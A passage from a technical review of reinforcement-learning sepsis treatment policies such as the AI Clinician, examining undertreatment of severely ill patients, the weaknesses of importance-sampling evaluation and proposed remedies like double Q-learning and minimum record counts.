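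The researchers grouped the time steps in the test data by SOFA score (below 5, 5 to 15, and above 15). Clinicians seldom gave vasopressors unless the score was very high. The network also recommended them sparingly in the low and medium groups, but in the high group its choices did not resemble the clinicians'. The paper shows these comparisons in shaded grids, without percentages.

Raghu and colleagues think this is probably because very few data points had such high scores. They also compared mortality with the gap between the recommended dose and the dose each patient received. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched in the medium group, but not in the high group, and the researchers warned that relying on the model might be unwise for patients in the high group. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because doctors give different doses to patients who differ in other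 ways.

A shortage of data is a plausible explanation, but the reward may also have discouraged vasopressors. In the SOFA score, a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 gets 1 circulation point without a vasopressor and up to 4 with one. Each extra SOFA point lowered the reward by 0.125, so starting the drug could lower it by 0.375 at once. The rewards for survival and death differed by 30, so this penalty was equivalent to a drop of 1.25 percentage points in the chance of survival. The 0.375 is restored when the patient comes off the drug, but the sickest patients often die before that.

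*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), published six months earlier, did not split its results by severity. It estimated hospital mortality at 12.8% and 11.2% under two learned policies, compared with 13.9% under the clinicians' policy. Such averages can hide a failure in a small group. If 2% of patients were in the high-severity group and the policy raised their mortality by 20 percentage points, overall mortality would rise by only 0.4 points.

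In the earlier paper, value estimates may also have been least reliable for patients with the worst outlook. Among 3,580 test patients, mortality generally fell as estimated value rose, but the relationship became erratic at the lowest values. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training examples in that range.

### The same network with a penalty

Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, aimed to fix the failure at high SOFA scores. They kept the database, reward and network design from the 2017 study and added the conservative Q-learning penalty, which lowers the values of actions that clinicians rarely took in similar patients.

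This comparison used the same three SOFA groups. Clinicians gave high vasopressor doses in the top group, and the plain Q-network did not match them. The conservative version came closer, recommending high doses in the top group and low doses in the other two. The comparison was also visual, with no number for how often the policies agreed. The plain network reproduced the 2017 model on the same database, so its failure does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

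The penalty was the main difference between the two networks. The plain network's choices in the top group therefore probably depended on high values for actions with little support in the records, which fits the criticism of Q-learning. But the penalty pulls a policy towards what clinicians did, whether or not they were right. If clinicians were giving these patients too much vasopressor, the conservative network would have learned to do the same, and the plain network's lower doses might have been better.

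A policy's resemblance to clinicians' decisions therefore doesn't prove that it benefits patients. Kaushik and colleagues did no off-policy evaluation and write that their model needs one. They found that mortality was lowest where doses matched the conservative network's recommendations, even in the top severity group. This finding has the same weakness as the 2017 comparison, because patients who received unusual doses may have been unusually ill.

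### Too little for the sickest and too much for the mildest

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) come closest to the full criticism in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*. They trained deep Q-networks on 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using one-hour steps, and varied the design to see how much the recommendations changed. The main reward was the hourly change in a patient's predicted odds of dying within 30 days.

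In high-risk patients, clinicians commonly gave the maximum level of both fluids and vasopressors, while the networks rarely recommended it. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the networks were five to seven times as likely to recommend a vasopressor as clinicians were to give one. This held for two versions of the network, which summarised patients' histories differently. Lu and colleagues describe the 2017 network as less aggressive than clinicians in high-risk patients too. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues reported recommendations of minimal treatment at very high SOFA scores.

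Across all patients, both networks gave vasopressors more often than clinicians did, so the overall figures hid the low doses for the sickest.

Lu and colleagues call these recommendations "clearly harmful actions rarely seen in the data". They suspect the networks extrapolated beyond the treatments in the records, or failed to correct for confounding by indication. However, they give no counts for the recommended actions, and they base their view of the harm on clinical judgement rather than measured outcomes.

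That judgement is easier to accept for some recommendations than for others. Withholding vasopressors from a patient in deep shock would be dangerous. But a network can "rarely give maximum doses" and still recommend the second-highest level, which is a substantial dose. For fluids, the current guideline accepts giving them sparingly after the initial treatment. Comparing maximum doses does not distinguish these cases.

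The pattern could also have a simpler cause than a preference for rare actions. A program that ignored severity and picked one of the 25 actions at random would give every patient a vasopressor 80% of the time and the maximum dose of both drugs 4% of the time. Compared with clinicians, it would overtreat the least sick patients and undertreat the sickest. Where clinicians usually give the highest doses, almost any disagreement means a lower dose. We would therefore expect undertreatment in this group from chance, confounding, or a network that responds too weakly to severity.

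The reward may also be a cause. The model that predicted the odds of death used each patient's history, including earlier treatment. Doctors raise the vasopressor dose when a patient gets worse, so the model may have learned to associate a rising dose with a higher risk of death. In that case, raising the dose would have lowered the reward even when the patient needed it.

When the researchers retrained one network from five random starting points, the resulting policies had similar estimated values but recommended vasopressors in quite different patterns. The severity comparison used the highest-scoring policy from each set. Both versions of the network undertreated the sickest patients, which makes the direction of the result more credible, but its size could depend on the starting point.

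### Sorting by SOFA score exaggerates the gap

Because the SOFA score depends partly on vasopressor dose, grouping patients by it can bias comparisons of treatment. Two equally ill patients might each have low blood pressure and 14 points from their other organs. The one not yet on a vasopressor scores 15 and falls in the medium group of the 2017 study, while the one on a moderate dose of norepinephrine scores 18 and falls in the high group.

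The high group therefore includes patients whose doctors had decided to treat them and excludes some equally sick patients whose doctors had not. This makes clinicians look more aggressive in that group than they would if the measure of illness ignored treatment, so a policy that recommends lower doses looks further from normal practice. Recalculating the score without the circulation points would show how much of the gap between the policy and clinicians remains.

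The studies by Raghu, Kaushik, Lu and their colleagues also all use the MIMIC-III database. It contains few very sick patients, so many of the same people probably appear in all three studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies from three separate hospitals would be.

### The patient left untreated

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with one-hour time steps on a sicker group of 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They did not sort these patients by SOFA score. In this group, 40% of patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which they translate into a mortality of about 30%, or about one fewer death for every ten patients.

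Jeter and colleagues then plotted the policy's recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg much of the time, yet the policy recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors. They concluded that the policy had not learned the connection between low blood pressure and the need for treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, objected that this model was very different from theirs and was trained on a small part of their data. They added that restricting the group to patients who had received both drugs removed many of the cases that show when not to start treatment. They also called the example "cherry-picked". The patient's doctors had accepted a blood pressure of about 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. The developers thought something outside the records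 probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data.

These objections are good reasons not to count this recommendation against the AI Clinician, and one patient cannot show how often a policy fails. But the doctors' unusual decision does not make the recommendation safe. If, for example, the family had agreed to limit treatment, the doctors were right to hold back, but the policy did not have that information. It could recommend the same for a patient with the same measurements and a good chance of recovery.

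The choice of patients may have encouraged undertreatment. Everyone in the group received a vasopressor at some point, so an hour without one came either before the patient needed it or after the patient had improved enough to stop. Patients who had improved often survived, so withholding the drug could look better than it was. Jeter and colleagues do not report how often clinicians had withheld both drugs in this patient's state, so it is unclear whether the recommended action was rare.

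### Hazardous decisions by clinicians and the AI Clinician

The main opposing evidence comes from Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Three of the six researchers had helped develop the AI Clinician. The team used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, then compared how often clinicians made them and how often the AI Clinician recommended them, using 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

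| Hazardous decision | Data points where it was possible | Clinicians made it | AI Clinician compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% | Less often |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluid, with low pressure and signs of too little fluid in the circulation | 661 | 54% | No significant difference |
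| Maximum fluid dose, with normal pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% | Less often |

In total, the AI Clinician chose a hazardous action 20,079 times and clinicians did so 21,489 times, a difference of about 7%.

This counts against the claim, at least as applied to the AI Clinician. The first row covers the failure that Jeter and colleagues feared, which is giving almost no treatment to a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. If the AI Clinician had generally withheld treatment from such patients, it should have done worse than clinicians on this test, but it did better.

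Festor and colleagues did not report the results by SOFA score, so they are weaker evidence about patients with very high scores. They did find that the patients clinicians left untreated despite low blood pressure tended to have lower SOFA scores and lower lactate. Doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well. The AI Clinician could beat the clinicians' total by treating more of them, while still giving too little treatment to patients with failing organs.

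The clinicians' rate of 54% also suggests that many of the "hazardous" decisions were deliberate. The researchers acknowledge that the data probably still included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. This would inflate the clinicians' count of hazardous decisions and make the learned policies look better by comparison. The significance test treats every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the differences are less certain than the p-values imply.

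The definitions also catch only extreme doses. The recommendation that Ji and colleagues traced to six survivors was for 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours, or 212 an hour, and 0.13 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. Both doses are below the hazard limits of 240 millilitres an hour and 0.65 micrograms, and the recommendation would pass all four tests whatever the patient's condition.

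The results are also weak evidence about unrestricted Q-learning, because the AI Clinician could not recommend actions with fewer than five records. Festor and colleagues did use Q-learning to train a second version, but subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision. This version made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than clinicians, and recommended low-dose vasopressors more often than the original. The researchers think it may have been correcting cases of untreated low blood pressure. If so, the original AI Clinician had left some of these patients untreated, though less often than clinicians.

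### Newer policies

The more recent *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) found a policy that does respond to severity. The researchers trained a program on 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. The program first learns a model that simulates how patients change, then improves its policy using both real and simulated patients. The researchers compared its choices with clinicians' at SOFA scores of 5 or below, 6 to 14, and 15 or above.

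Clinicians treated patients more aggressively as severity scores rose. The new policy also recommended more vasopressor for the sickest patients, though little fluid. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that the policy had learned to adapt treatment to severity. Learned policies therefore don't always undertreat the sickest patients.

But in the high group, whenever the policy's vasopressor dose differed from the clinicians' dose, it was lower. This is partly unavoidable, because the policy cannot go above the highest dose level when a patient is already on it. Still, the disagreement is in the same direction as in the older studies, and the lower fluid doses add to it.

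In every group except the high one, mortality was lowest where clinicians' doses matched the policy's. The high group was also the exception in 2017. Xu and colleagues suggest that this exception may reflect poor current practice for very sick patients, but confounding or a small number of patients would explain it equally well.

The older methods in the comparison adapted less clearly to severity. A double deep Q-network and a batch-constrained version spread their choices widely across the 25 actions, which the researchers interpret as possible instability. Two other programs that learned from simulated patients recommended low doses at every level of severity. These results also come from charts, without counts of the records supporting each choice.

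The overall mortality estimate for the new policy covers patients at all levels of severity, so it does not show whether the policy helps the sickest. The figures are also inconsistent, because the estimate of 14.25% falls below its 95% confidence interval, which starts at 14.6%.

Other researchers have tried to keep learned policies away from the highest-risk patients. The system in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) sorts newly admitted patients into groups with similar measurements. If more than 75% of the past patients in a group died, the system flags the new patient for immediate clinical intervention. It directs its learned recommendations at patients in groups with 40% to 75% mortality, who are still very ill.

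The paper does not report what the policy recommends at different levels of severity, so readers cannot tell whether this precaution was necessary. In many of the paper's highest-risk groups, every patient died, so a program that learns from survival cannot use their records to rank treatments.

### Severe illness, rare actions and harm

None of these studies shows both that a policy recommended rare actions to severely ill patients and that following those recommendations would have harmed them.

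| Study | Severely ill patients? | Counted the records behind recommendations? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Yes | No | None, only a difference from clinicians |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | No, but they describe the actions as rare | Clinical judgement |
| Jeter and colleagues | Yes, with one detailed example | No | Clinical judgement |
| Ji and colleagues | Mostly no | Yes | Clinical judgement |
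| Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues | Yes, children on ECMO | Partly, by testing minimum counts | None, only a difference from clinicians |
| Festor and colleagues | Some, but not sorted by SOFA score | No | Fewer expert-defined hazards than clinicians |

The missing counts would be fairly easy to produce for sepsis, because MIMIC-III is available to researchers and the code for the 2017 network is public. A researcher could take the time steps with SOFA scores above 15 and count how often clinicians chose the recommended action in similar patients. Harm is much harder to establish. The records may include few severely ill patients who received the recommended action, and their doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for choosing it.

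## Would testing catch a harmful recommendation?

Researchers can't observe how past patients would have done under a different treatment policy, so they use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from records of patients treated under the clinicians' policy. This method can reveal a harmful recommendation only if some patients in the records received the recommended treatment and the estimate weights their outcomes properly. Rarely used treatments seldom meet either condition.

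### How importance sampling works

The most common form of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling. It averages the recorded outcomes, but gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. In the version that Gottesman and colleagues describe, one patient's weight is a product with one factor for each time step:

w = [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [πₑ(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

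In each factor, s is the patient's state and a is the action the doctors took. The top line is the probability that the new policy would take that action, and the bottom line is the probability that clinicians take it, estimated from how often they did. The value of the policy is then the average of weight times outcome over all N patients, where the outcome R is +100 for survival and −100 for death:

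V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Dividing by the probability that clinicians would choose an action corrects for how rarely they chose it. If they chose it for one patient in ten, each patient who received it represents ten patients.

A learned policy usually recommends a single action in each state, so it assigns that action a probability of 1 and the others 0. If the doctors chose a different action even once, the patient's weight is therefore 0. Here is an invented example with three patients and two time steps each.

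| Patient | How often clinicians chose the recorded actions | Does the new policy agree? | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 20% | At both steps | 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 | Survived |
| B | 80%, then 50% | At both steps | 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 | Died |
| C | 80%, then 90% | Only at the first step | 0 | Died |

The estimated value is (10 × 100 − 2.5 × 100 + 0)/3 = 250, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Researchers often prefer weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This gives 750/12.5 = 60, which corresponds to 80% survival, even though two of the three patients died.

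Patient C's outcome has no effect on either figure. Suppose that at the second step the policy recommended a deadly dose that clinicians chose 1% of the time in C's state. C's record can't show that the dose is deadly, because C didn't receive it. Among a hundred patients like C, about one would have received it, and that patient would have a weight of at least 100. The estimate therefore either leaves out the dose's effect or depends heavily on one or two patients.

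Ji and colleagues traced an unusual recommendation in one state to six patients who survived. Clinicians had chosen that action in 6 of 632 visits to the state. A test set a quarter the size of the training data would contain one or two more examples, and those patients would count in the evaluation only if their doctors had also chosen the actions the policy recommends at every other step.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

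In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues tried four versions of importance sampling on their sepsis patients. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% and testing it on the rest. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero.

Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a policy is much less likely to agree with clinicians throughout a long stay. If it had a 40% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match a whole three-step stay 6% of the time and a 13-step stay about once in 150,000. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 test patients, whose stays averaged six steps. The test therefore mainly covers people who soon left intensive care or died, and very few who were ill for days.

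Possible values ranged from −100 to 100, but the unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. The weighted estimates were plausible, but the best-scoring policy depended on which version was used. In one version, which also used a model of patients' outcomes to reduce noise, the learned policy scored higher than the clinicians. Without the model, that advantage disappeared, and the highest-scoring policy was to give no drugs to anyone.

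Researchers can also skip the weights and calculate a policy's value directly from the estimated transitions between states. This estimate was far more stable but too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95, a final reward of 100 for survival, and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 100 × 0.95¹³, or 51. The estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to shrink to about seven steps. The clinicians' policy, with an actual mortality of 21%, was worth about 30.

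The model and the policy came from the same training data, so the same lucky outcomes count twice. If six survivors make a dose look perfect during training, they will also make it look perfect in this kind of test.

A third check compares mortality with the gap between the recommended dose and the dose each patient received. Several studies described earlier reported that mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same comparison for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both plots showed the same pattern, and for vasopressors the curves for the random, no-treatment and learned policies were indistinguishable.

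A graph of death rates against the gap between recommended and actual doses can make even random dosing look good, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels are also tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give, so the gap is usually close to the actual dose. The graph therefore cannot show whether a particular recommendation is harmful.

### The zero-drug dispute

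In the original AI Clinician study, a policy of giving no drugs had also scored higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test", and they suspected that the evaluation had inflated the AI Clinician's score in the same way.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate discards everyone who received a drug and keeps only the healthiest patients. They argued that this did not apply to the AI Clinician, because it recommends very different actions from the zero-drug policy. They added that the clinicians' policy is closer to zero-drug than the AI Clinician's is, yet it had the lowest value of the three.

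This explanation of the zero-drug score is right, and Gottesman and colleagues had already given it in 2018. In principle, importance sampling corrects for the problem by giving a very large weight to the few severely ill patients who went untreated, but the correction fails when the data contain no such patients.

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 20 are severely ill. Doctors withhold drugs from half of the mildly ill patients and 5% of the severely ill ones. Mildly ill patients have a 95% chance of surviving with or without drugs, while severely ill patients have a 50% chance with drugs and a 10% chance without. About 86% of all patients would then survive under the clinicians' policy, and 78% would survive if no one were treated.

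On average, the sample contains 40 untreated mild patients with a weight of 2 each and one untreated severe patient with a weight of 20, which restores the true ratio of 80 mild patients to 20 severe ones. But there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that doctors treated all 20 severe patients. In that case, weighted importance sampling uses only the mild patients and estimates survival under the zero-drug policy at about 95%. Samples with no untreated severe patients become much more common when a patient must go untreated for many steps in a row to count toward the estimate.

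The rest of the developers' reply is less convincing. If a policy recommends one action per state, its estimate uses only the patients whose doctors happened to agree with it. The AI Clinician's group differs from the zero-drug policy's, but it may still be healthier than average. The low value of the clinicians' policy is not evidence against this kind of selection either. Every patient matches that policy, so every death counts in its estimate, and a policy evaluated on a healthier group would score higher, as both of the others did.

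However, Jeter and colleagues showed only that the evaluation could favour a policy that avoids difficult patients. The AI Clinician's higher average vasopressor dose is good evidence that it did not withhold treatment from everyone. Researchers could check whether its score was inflated by comparing how ill the matched patients were with how ill the rest were.

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, showed that a program can exploit the estimate as Jeter and colleagues feared. In their example, half of the situations are favourable, where one action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. In the other half, some actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best possible policy averages 0.

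A program that searches for the policy with the highest weighted score can choose actions that nobody took in the unfavourable situations. All the bad outcomes then have zero weight, and the policy's estimated value is 1, which no real policy could achieve. Its true value may be well below 0, because some untried actions carry a penalty of 5.

The same researchers measured the error in a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy, where they could run each policy to find its true value. On their scale, random treatment scores 0 and the best policy found by trial and error scores 100. Policies from batch-constrained Q-learning had an average true value of about 14, but weighted importance sampling on held-back data estimated it at about 94. In a second version of the simulator, which gave the program more complete information about each patient, the average overestimate for the same method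 was 15 points.

Holding back test data did not prevent these errors, because a policy that avoids recommending the treatments the worst-off patients received in the training data tends to do the same for similar patients in the test data. The AI Clinician faced a milder version of this risk, because its developers used the same type of estimate to choose it from 500 finished policies.

### Random policies ahead of learned ones

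A working evaluation method should rank an obviously bad policy below ordinary care. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied this test to MIMIC-III sepsis data. They compared ten policies on nine measures, using three rewards, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies were deliberately naive, such as picking doses at random or always giving the maximum. One of the other five imitated clinicians.

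The table shows results for all test patients. The reward, based on an early-warning score, subtracts points at each step for abnormal vital signs, so values closer to zero are better. The doubly robust method combines importance weights with a model that predicts outcomes.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
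| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Clinicians' actual result | −4.39 | −4.39 |

With weighted importance sampling, random doses scored better than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies. With the doubly robust method, every policy scored above the clinicians, including one that gives every patient the maximum dose. Some of the gaps between policies are small compared with the variation between runs, so the exact ranking matters less than how well random and maximum dosing scored.

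The deep Q-network scored near the top on both measures, although it agreed with clinicians far less often than the imitating policy did (0.06 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). An unusual policy can therefore score very well, and the score cannot show whether it is better or worse than normal care. The results also depended on the reward, since the learned policies generally did beat the naive ones when the reward was survival alone.

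Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the estimate of the clinicians' policy. The largest weights go to patients who received treatments that clinicians were unlikely to choose, and the estimated probabilities are least accurate for these patients. If the true probability is 2% and the estimate is 1%, the weight doubles from 50 to 100. The same one-percentage-point error at a probability of 50% changes the weight only from 2 to 2.04. A standard technique for correcting the probabilities made the largest weights even larger.

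Rhee's stroke study had similar trouble with a rare treatment. Doctors chose an anticoagulant, one of the six drug strategies, in only 2.5% of prescriptions, but the learned policy recommended it much more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots. The importance weights became so extreme that the estimate effectively depended on few patients, so Rhee used a predictive model instead. Anticoagulants are a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, so the advice may well have been good. But the evaluation now depended on a model's predictions, which can be wrong in the same way as the Q-values behind the recommendation.

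### A benchmark with invented outcomes

Researchers don't need importance sampling in ICU-Sepsis, the simulated intensive care unit described earlier, because they can run any policy in it and count the survivors. However, only 2,238 of its state-action combinations have more than 20 records, and its developers had to invent the outcomes of the other 15,587.

The default setting treats these unsupported actions as average, so a dose that would kill most patients looks as good as ordinary treatment, and no test on the default benchmark could reveal the danger. The software also has a setting that treats every unsupported action as fatal. Alif and colleagues used the two settings to calculate how good or bad each policy could be.

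The lower limit on survival assumes that unsupported actions are always fatal. Because no outcome is worse than death, this assumption gives a true minimum for any policy. Under the clinicians' policy in the simulation, for example, 41.6% of patients survive without receiving an unsupported action, 10.8% die without receiving one, and 47.6% receive at least one. The lower limit is therefore 41.6%. If everyone who receives an unsupported action survives, survival is 41.6 + 47.6 = 89.2%.

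The default setting gives a lower maximum, but only under the extra assumption that unsupported actions are no better than the average of the supported ones in the same state. Alif and colleagues call this assumption "no hidden benefit". With it, the maximum for the clinicians' policy is 78.2%.

| Policy | Patients who receive an unsupported action | Survival if these actions are fatal | Survival if they are average | Survival if they always save the patient |
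|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported actions | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, free to use any action | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Conservative Q-learning, free to use any action | 3.6% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy is certain to beat another only if its worst case is better than the other's best case. The best supported policy (87.5%) beats unrestricted batch-constrained Q-learning (at most 83.8%) whatever effects the unsupported actions have. But it is not certain to beat the clinicians, who could reach 89.2%, or even the random policy. The default setting does not show this uncertainty and ranks the random policy almost level with the clinicians.

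Alif and colleagues then compared 50 learned policies on each of 50 simulated datasets. Among pairs in which at least one policy might use an unsupported action, the data alone were enough to settle the comparison in only 6.6%. Assuming that unsupported actions had no hidden benefit raised this share to 46.3%, but allowing them even a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit lowered it to 24.9%. For unrestricted batch-constrained Q-learning, that tenth is less than half a percentage point of survival.

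Their method shows when a comparison depends on unsupported actions, but it treats the estimates for supported actions as correct. Alif and colleagues tested how much this matters on a separate sepsis simulator whose true probabilities they knew. With the true probabilities for supported actions, none of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. Anyone working with hospital data has to estimate these probabilities from records. When Alif and colleagues did so with simulated records, 10.6% of settled comparisons were wrong.

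Leaving patients' diabetes status out of the state raised the error rate to 43.7%. This is the kind of confounding described earlier, and no assumption about unsupported actions can correct it. The researchers also calculated limits that fully account for chance in the supported actions. With 2,000 to 10,000 simulated patients, those limits covered 94% of the possible range and were too wide to settle any comparison.

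Some new work still uses the default assumption. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) starts from the benchmark's default version and merges its states into 48 groups to test a new way of estimating policy values. This test can show whether the method recovers the simulator's values, but not whether it would detect harm from a treatment whose effects were made up for the simulator.

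### Review by clinicians

People can examine a recommendation even when too few patients received it to measure its effect. Ji and colleagues inspected individual patients and found the recommendation that was based on six survivors, which Festor and colleagues' list of hazardous doses would not have flagged. A clinician at the bedside might also catch such errors, and many proposals for these systems assume that a doctor will make the final decision.

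The most direct evidence on how that might work is from a study by Sivaraman and colleagues. They retrained the AI Clinician and estimated its value at 83.8 using weighted importance sampling, similar to the original. The 24 clinicians saw its advice in a different form for each of three patients: as text alone, with the measurements that had most influenced the patient's state, or with a ranking of five possible treatments.

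Participants chose the same treatment as the program 42% of the time when they saw its advice. Without seeing it, they would have agreed 33% of the time, and with so few decisions the difference could easily be chance. The researchers found four patterns of behaviour:

- Seven participants ignored the advice in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated with it, accepting some parts and rejecting or delaying others.
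- Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

Most participants did not follow the program blindly, but partial acceptance of its advice creates a problem for testing. In 14 of the 36 decisions made by the negotiating group, the clinician agreed with the advice on fluids or vasopressors but not both. The patient would then receive a combination that the program did not recommend, and the policy's estimated value does not apply to that combination.

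The negotiating clinicians were more willing to accept unusual advice when a patient seemed stable than when the patient was getting worse. Their caution with worsening patients could protect the sickest from some dangerous recommendations. It offers stable patients less protection from overtreatment, and Ji and colleagues found most of the rare, aggressive recommendations among those patients.

The ranking of five treatments used colour to show how often clinicians had chosen each one. One participant had planned to restart a vasopressor but decided against it after seeing how few others had done so. One of the two participants who always accepted at least part of the advice followed the program, reasoning that a higher score meant better outcomes. A treatment can get a high score because a few patients happened to survive after receiving it, so showing the number of records is useful only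 if clinicians treat a small number as a warning.

Eleven participants said they would gather more information at the bedside first. For example, they might raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to see whether extra fluid was likely to help. The program didn't have the results of these checks, so the checks could reveal errors caused by information missing from the state.

However, the study did not measure how often clinicians catch harmful advice, since the researchers did not plant any dangerous recommendations. It also let participants choose only whether to start or increase a treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. A clinician's agreement to "increase vasopressors" therefore did not show whether she would have accepted the recommended dose.

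Researchers can also test a program's reasoning by changing part of a patient's data and seeing how the recommendation changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* calls this a counterfactual audit. When tested on MIMIC-IV without retraining, the Medical Decision Transformer described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.10 in one such audit, ten times that of the paper's own model. The paper attributes this to the older model's reliance on correlations with past treatment. A counterfactual audit doesn't require data from patients who received the recommended dose, so it can examine rare actions. But it can find only the errors its designers think to look for, and passing it does not show that patients would do better.

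### Tests on patients

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing, a study that follows new patients, before anyone could use it in care. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues noted that this testing had still not happened. By December 2026, apparently nobody had published a trial in which such a policy guided fluids or vasopressors for patients with sepsis.

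Even the larger recent studies rely on existing records. OVISS developed a policy for when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients in septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. The study included 14,453 patients from four existing datasets and used 3,608 of them for training, according to The Bottom Line's review, *OVISS*. Whether to start one drug is easier to evaluate than a choice among 25 dose combinations, because many more patients' treatment will match the policy. Testing at other hospitals also shows whether the result depends on one hospital's habits. But doctors chose who received vasopressin in all four datasets, so the same unrecorded reasons could distort the result in all of them.

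A randomised trial would remove that problem, because chance would decide which patients' doctors saw the advice. It could still miss a rare harmful recommendation. Suppose a policy gives dangerous advice to 1% of patients and raises their mortality by 20 percentage points. If 20% of patients would otherwise die, the policy would raise overall mortality to 20.2%. Researchers would need more than 600,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A small benefit for the other 99% would hide the harm.

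Before a trial, hospitals could look for such cases by running the program on current patients without showing its recommendations to their doctors, who would treat them as usual. Other clinicians would review the recommendations that differed most from normal care, and could ask about facts missing from the records while the patient was still in the hospital. They could judge only whether the advice looked dangerous, since nobody would have received the treatment.

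## Do the proposed remedies work?

Most proposed remedies try to stop a program from choosing a treatment just because a few patients happened to do well on it. Some change the treatment's score, and others remove it from the options or warn the doctor about it.

### Double Q-learning

Plain Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to value it, so a lucky result affects both steps. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of values, Q and Q′. It picks the action with one and looks up its value in the other:

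Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q′(s′, the action with the highest Q in s′)

In the earlier example with eight rare doses, the highest Q-value in the severe state averaged +20, so the program chose treatment A one step earlier, although B was better. If the program instead estimated the chosen dose's value from a second, independent set of records, that value would average about −35, which matches the 32% survival of patients treated as the program recommends. Treatment A would then be worth 0.5 × (−35) + 0.5 × 60, or about 12, and the program would correctly choose B, worth 30. But a patient who reached the severe state anyway would still get the dose that looked best by chance, because the program recommends whichever action has the highest Q-value there.

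Hospitals also have no second set of records for the same situation. In the original 2010 version of double Q-learning, the program updates one of two tables at random after each experience. If it goes through a fixed set of records many times, every patient eventually affects both tables, and both end up with the same values as plain Q-learning. Splitting the patients permanently would prevent this, but it would divide five records into two and three. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) gives the usual version for neural networks, in which Q′ is an older copy of the same network. It learned from the same patients, so it shares many of the same errors.

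Nambiar and colleagues tested a double deep Q-network on records from 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the network chose among 13 options, such as leaving the drugs unchanged or starting a particular new one. It agreed with the doctors at only 1.5% of visits, whereas random choices would have agreed at about 8%. Double Q-learning did not stop this network from preferring uncommon actions. The network favoured starting new drugs, while the doctors left the drugs unchanged at 64% of visits.

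### Minimum record counts

A minimum count removes every action with too few records in the patient's state. It also keeps those actions out of the update, so their errors cannot spread to earlier decisions. But a low minimum still lets noisy estimates through. The AI Clinician's minimum of five, for example, allowed the rare recommendations that Ji and colleagues found.

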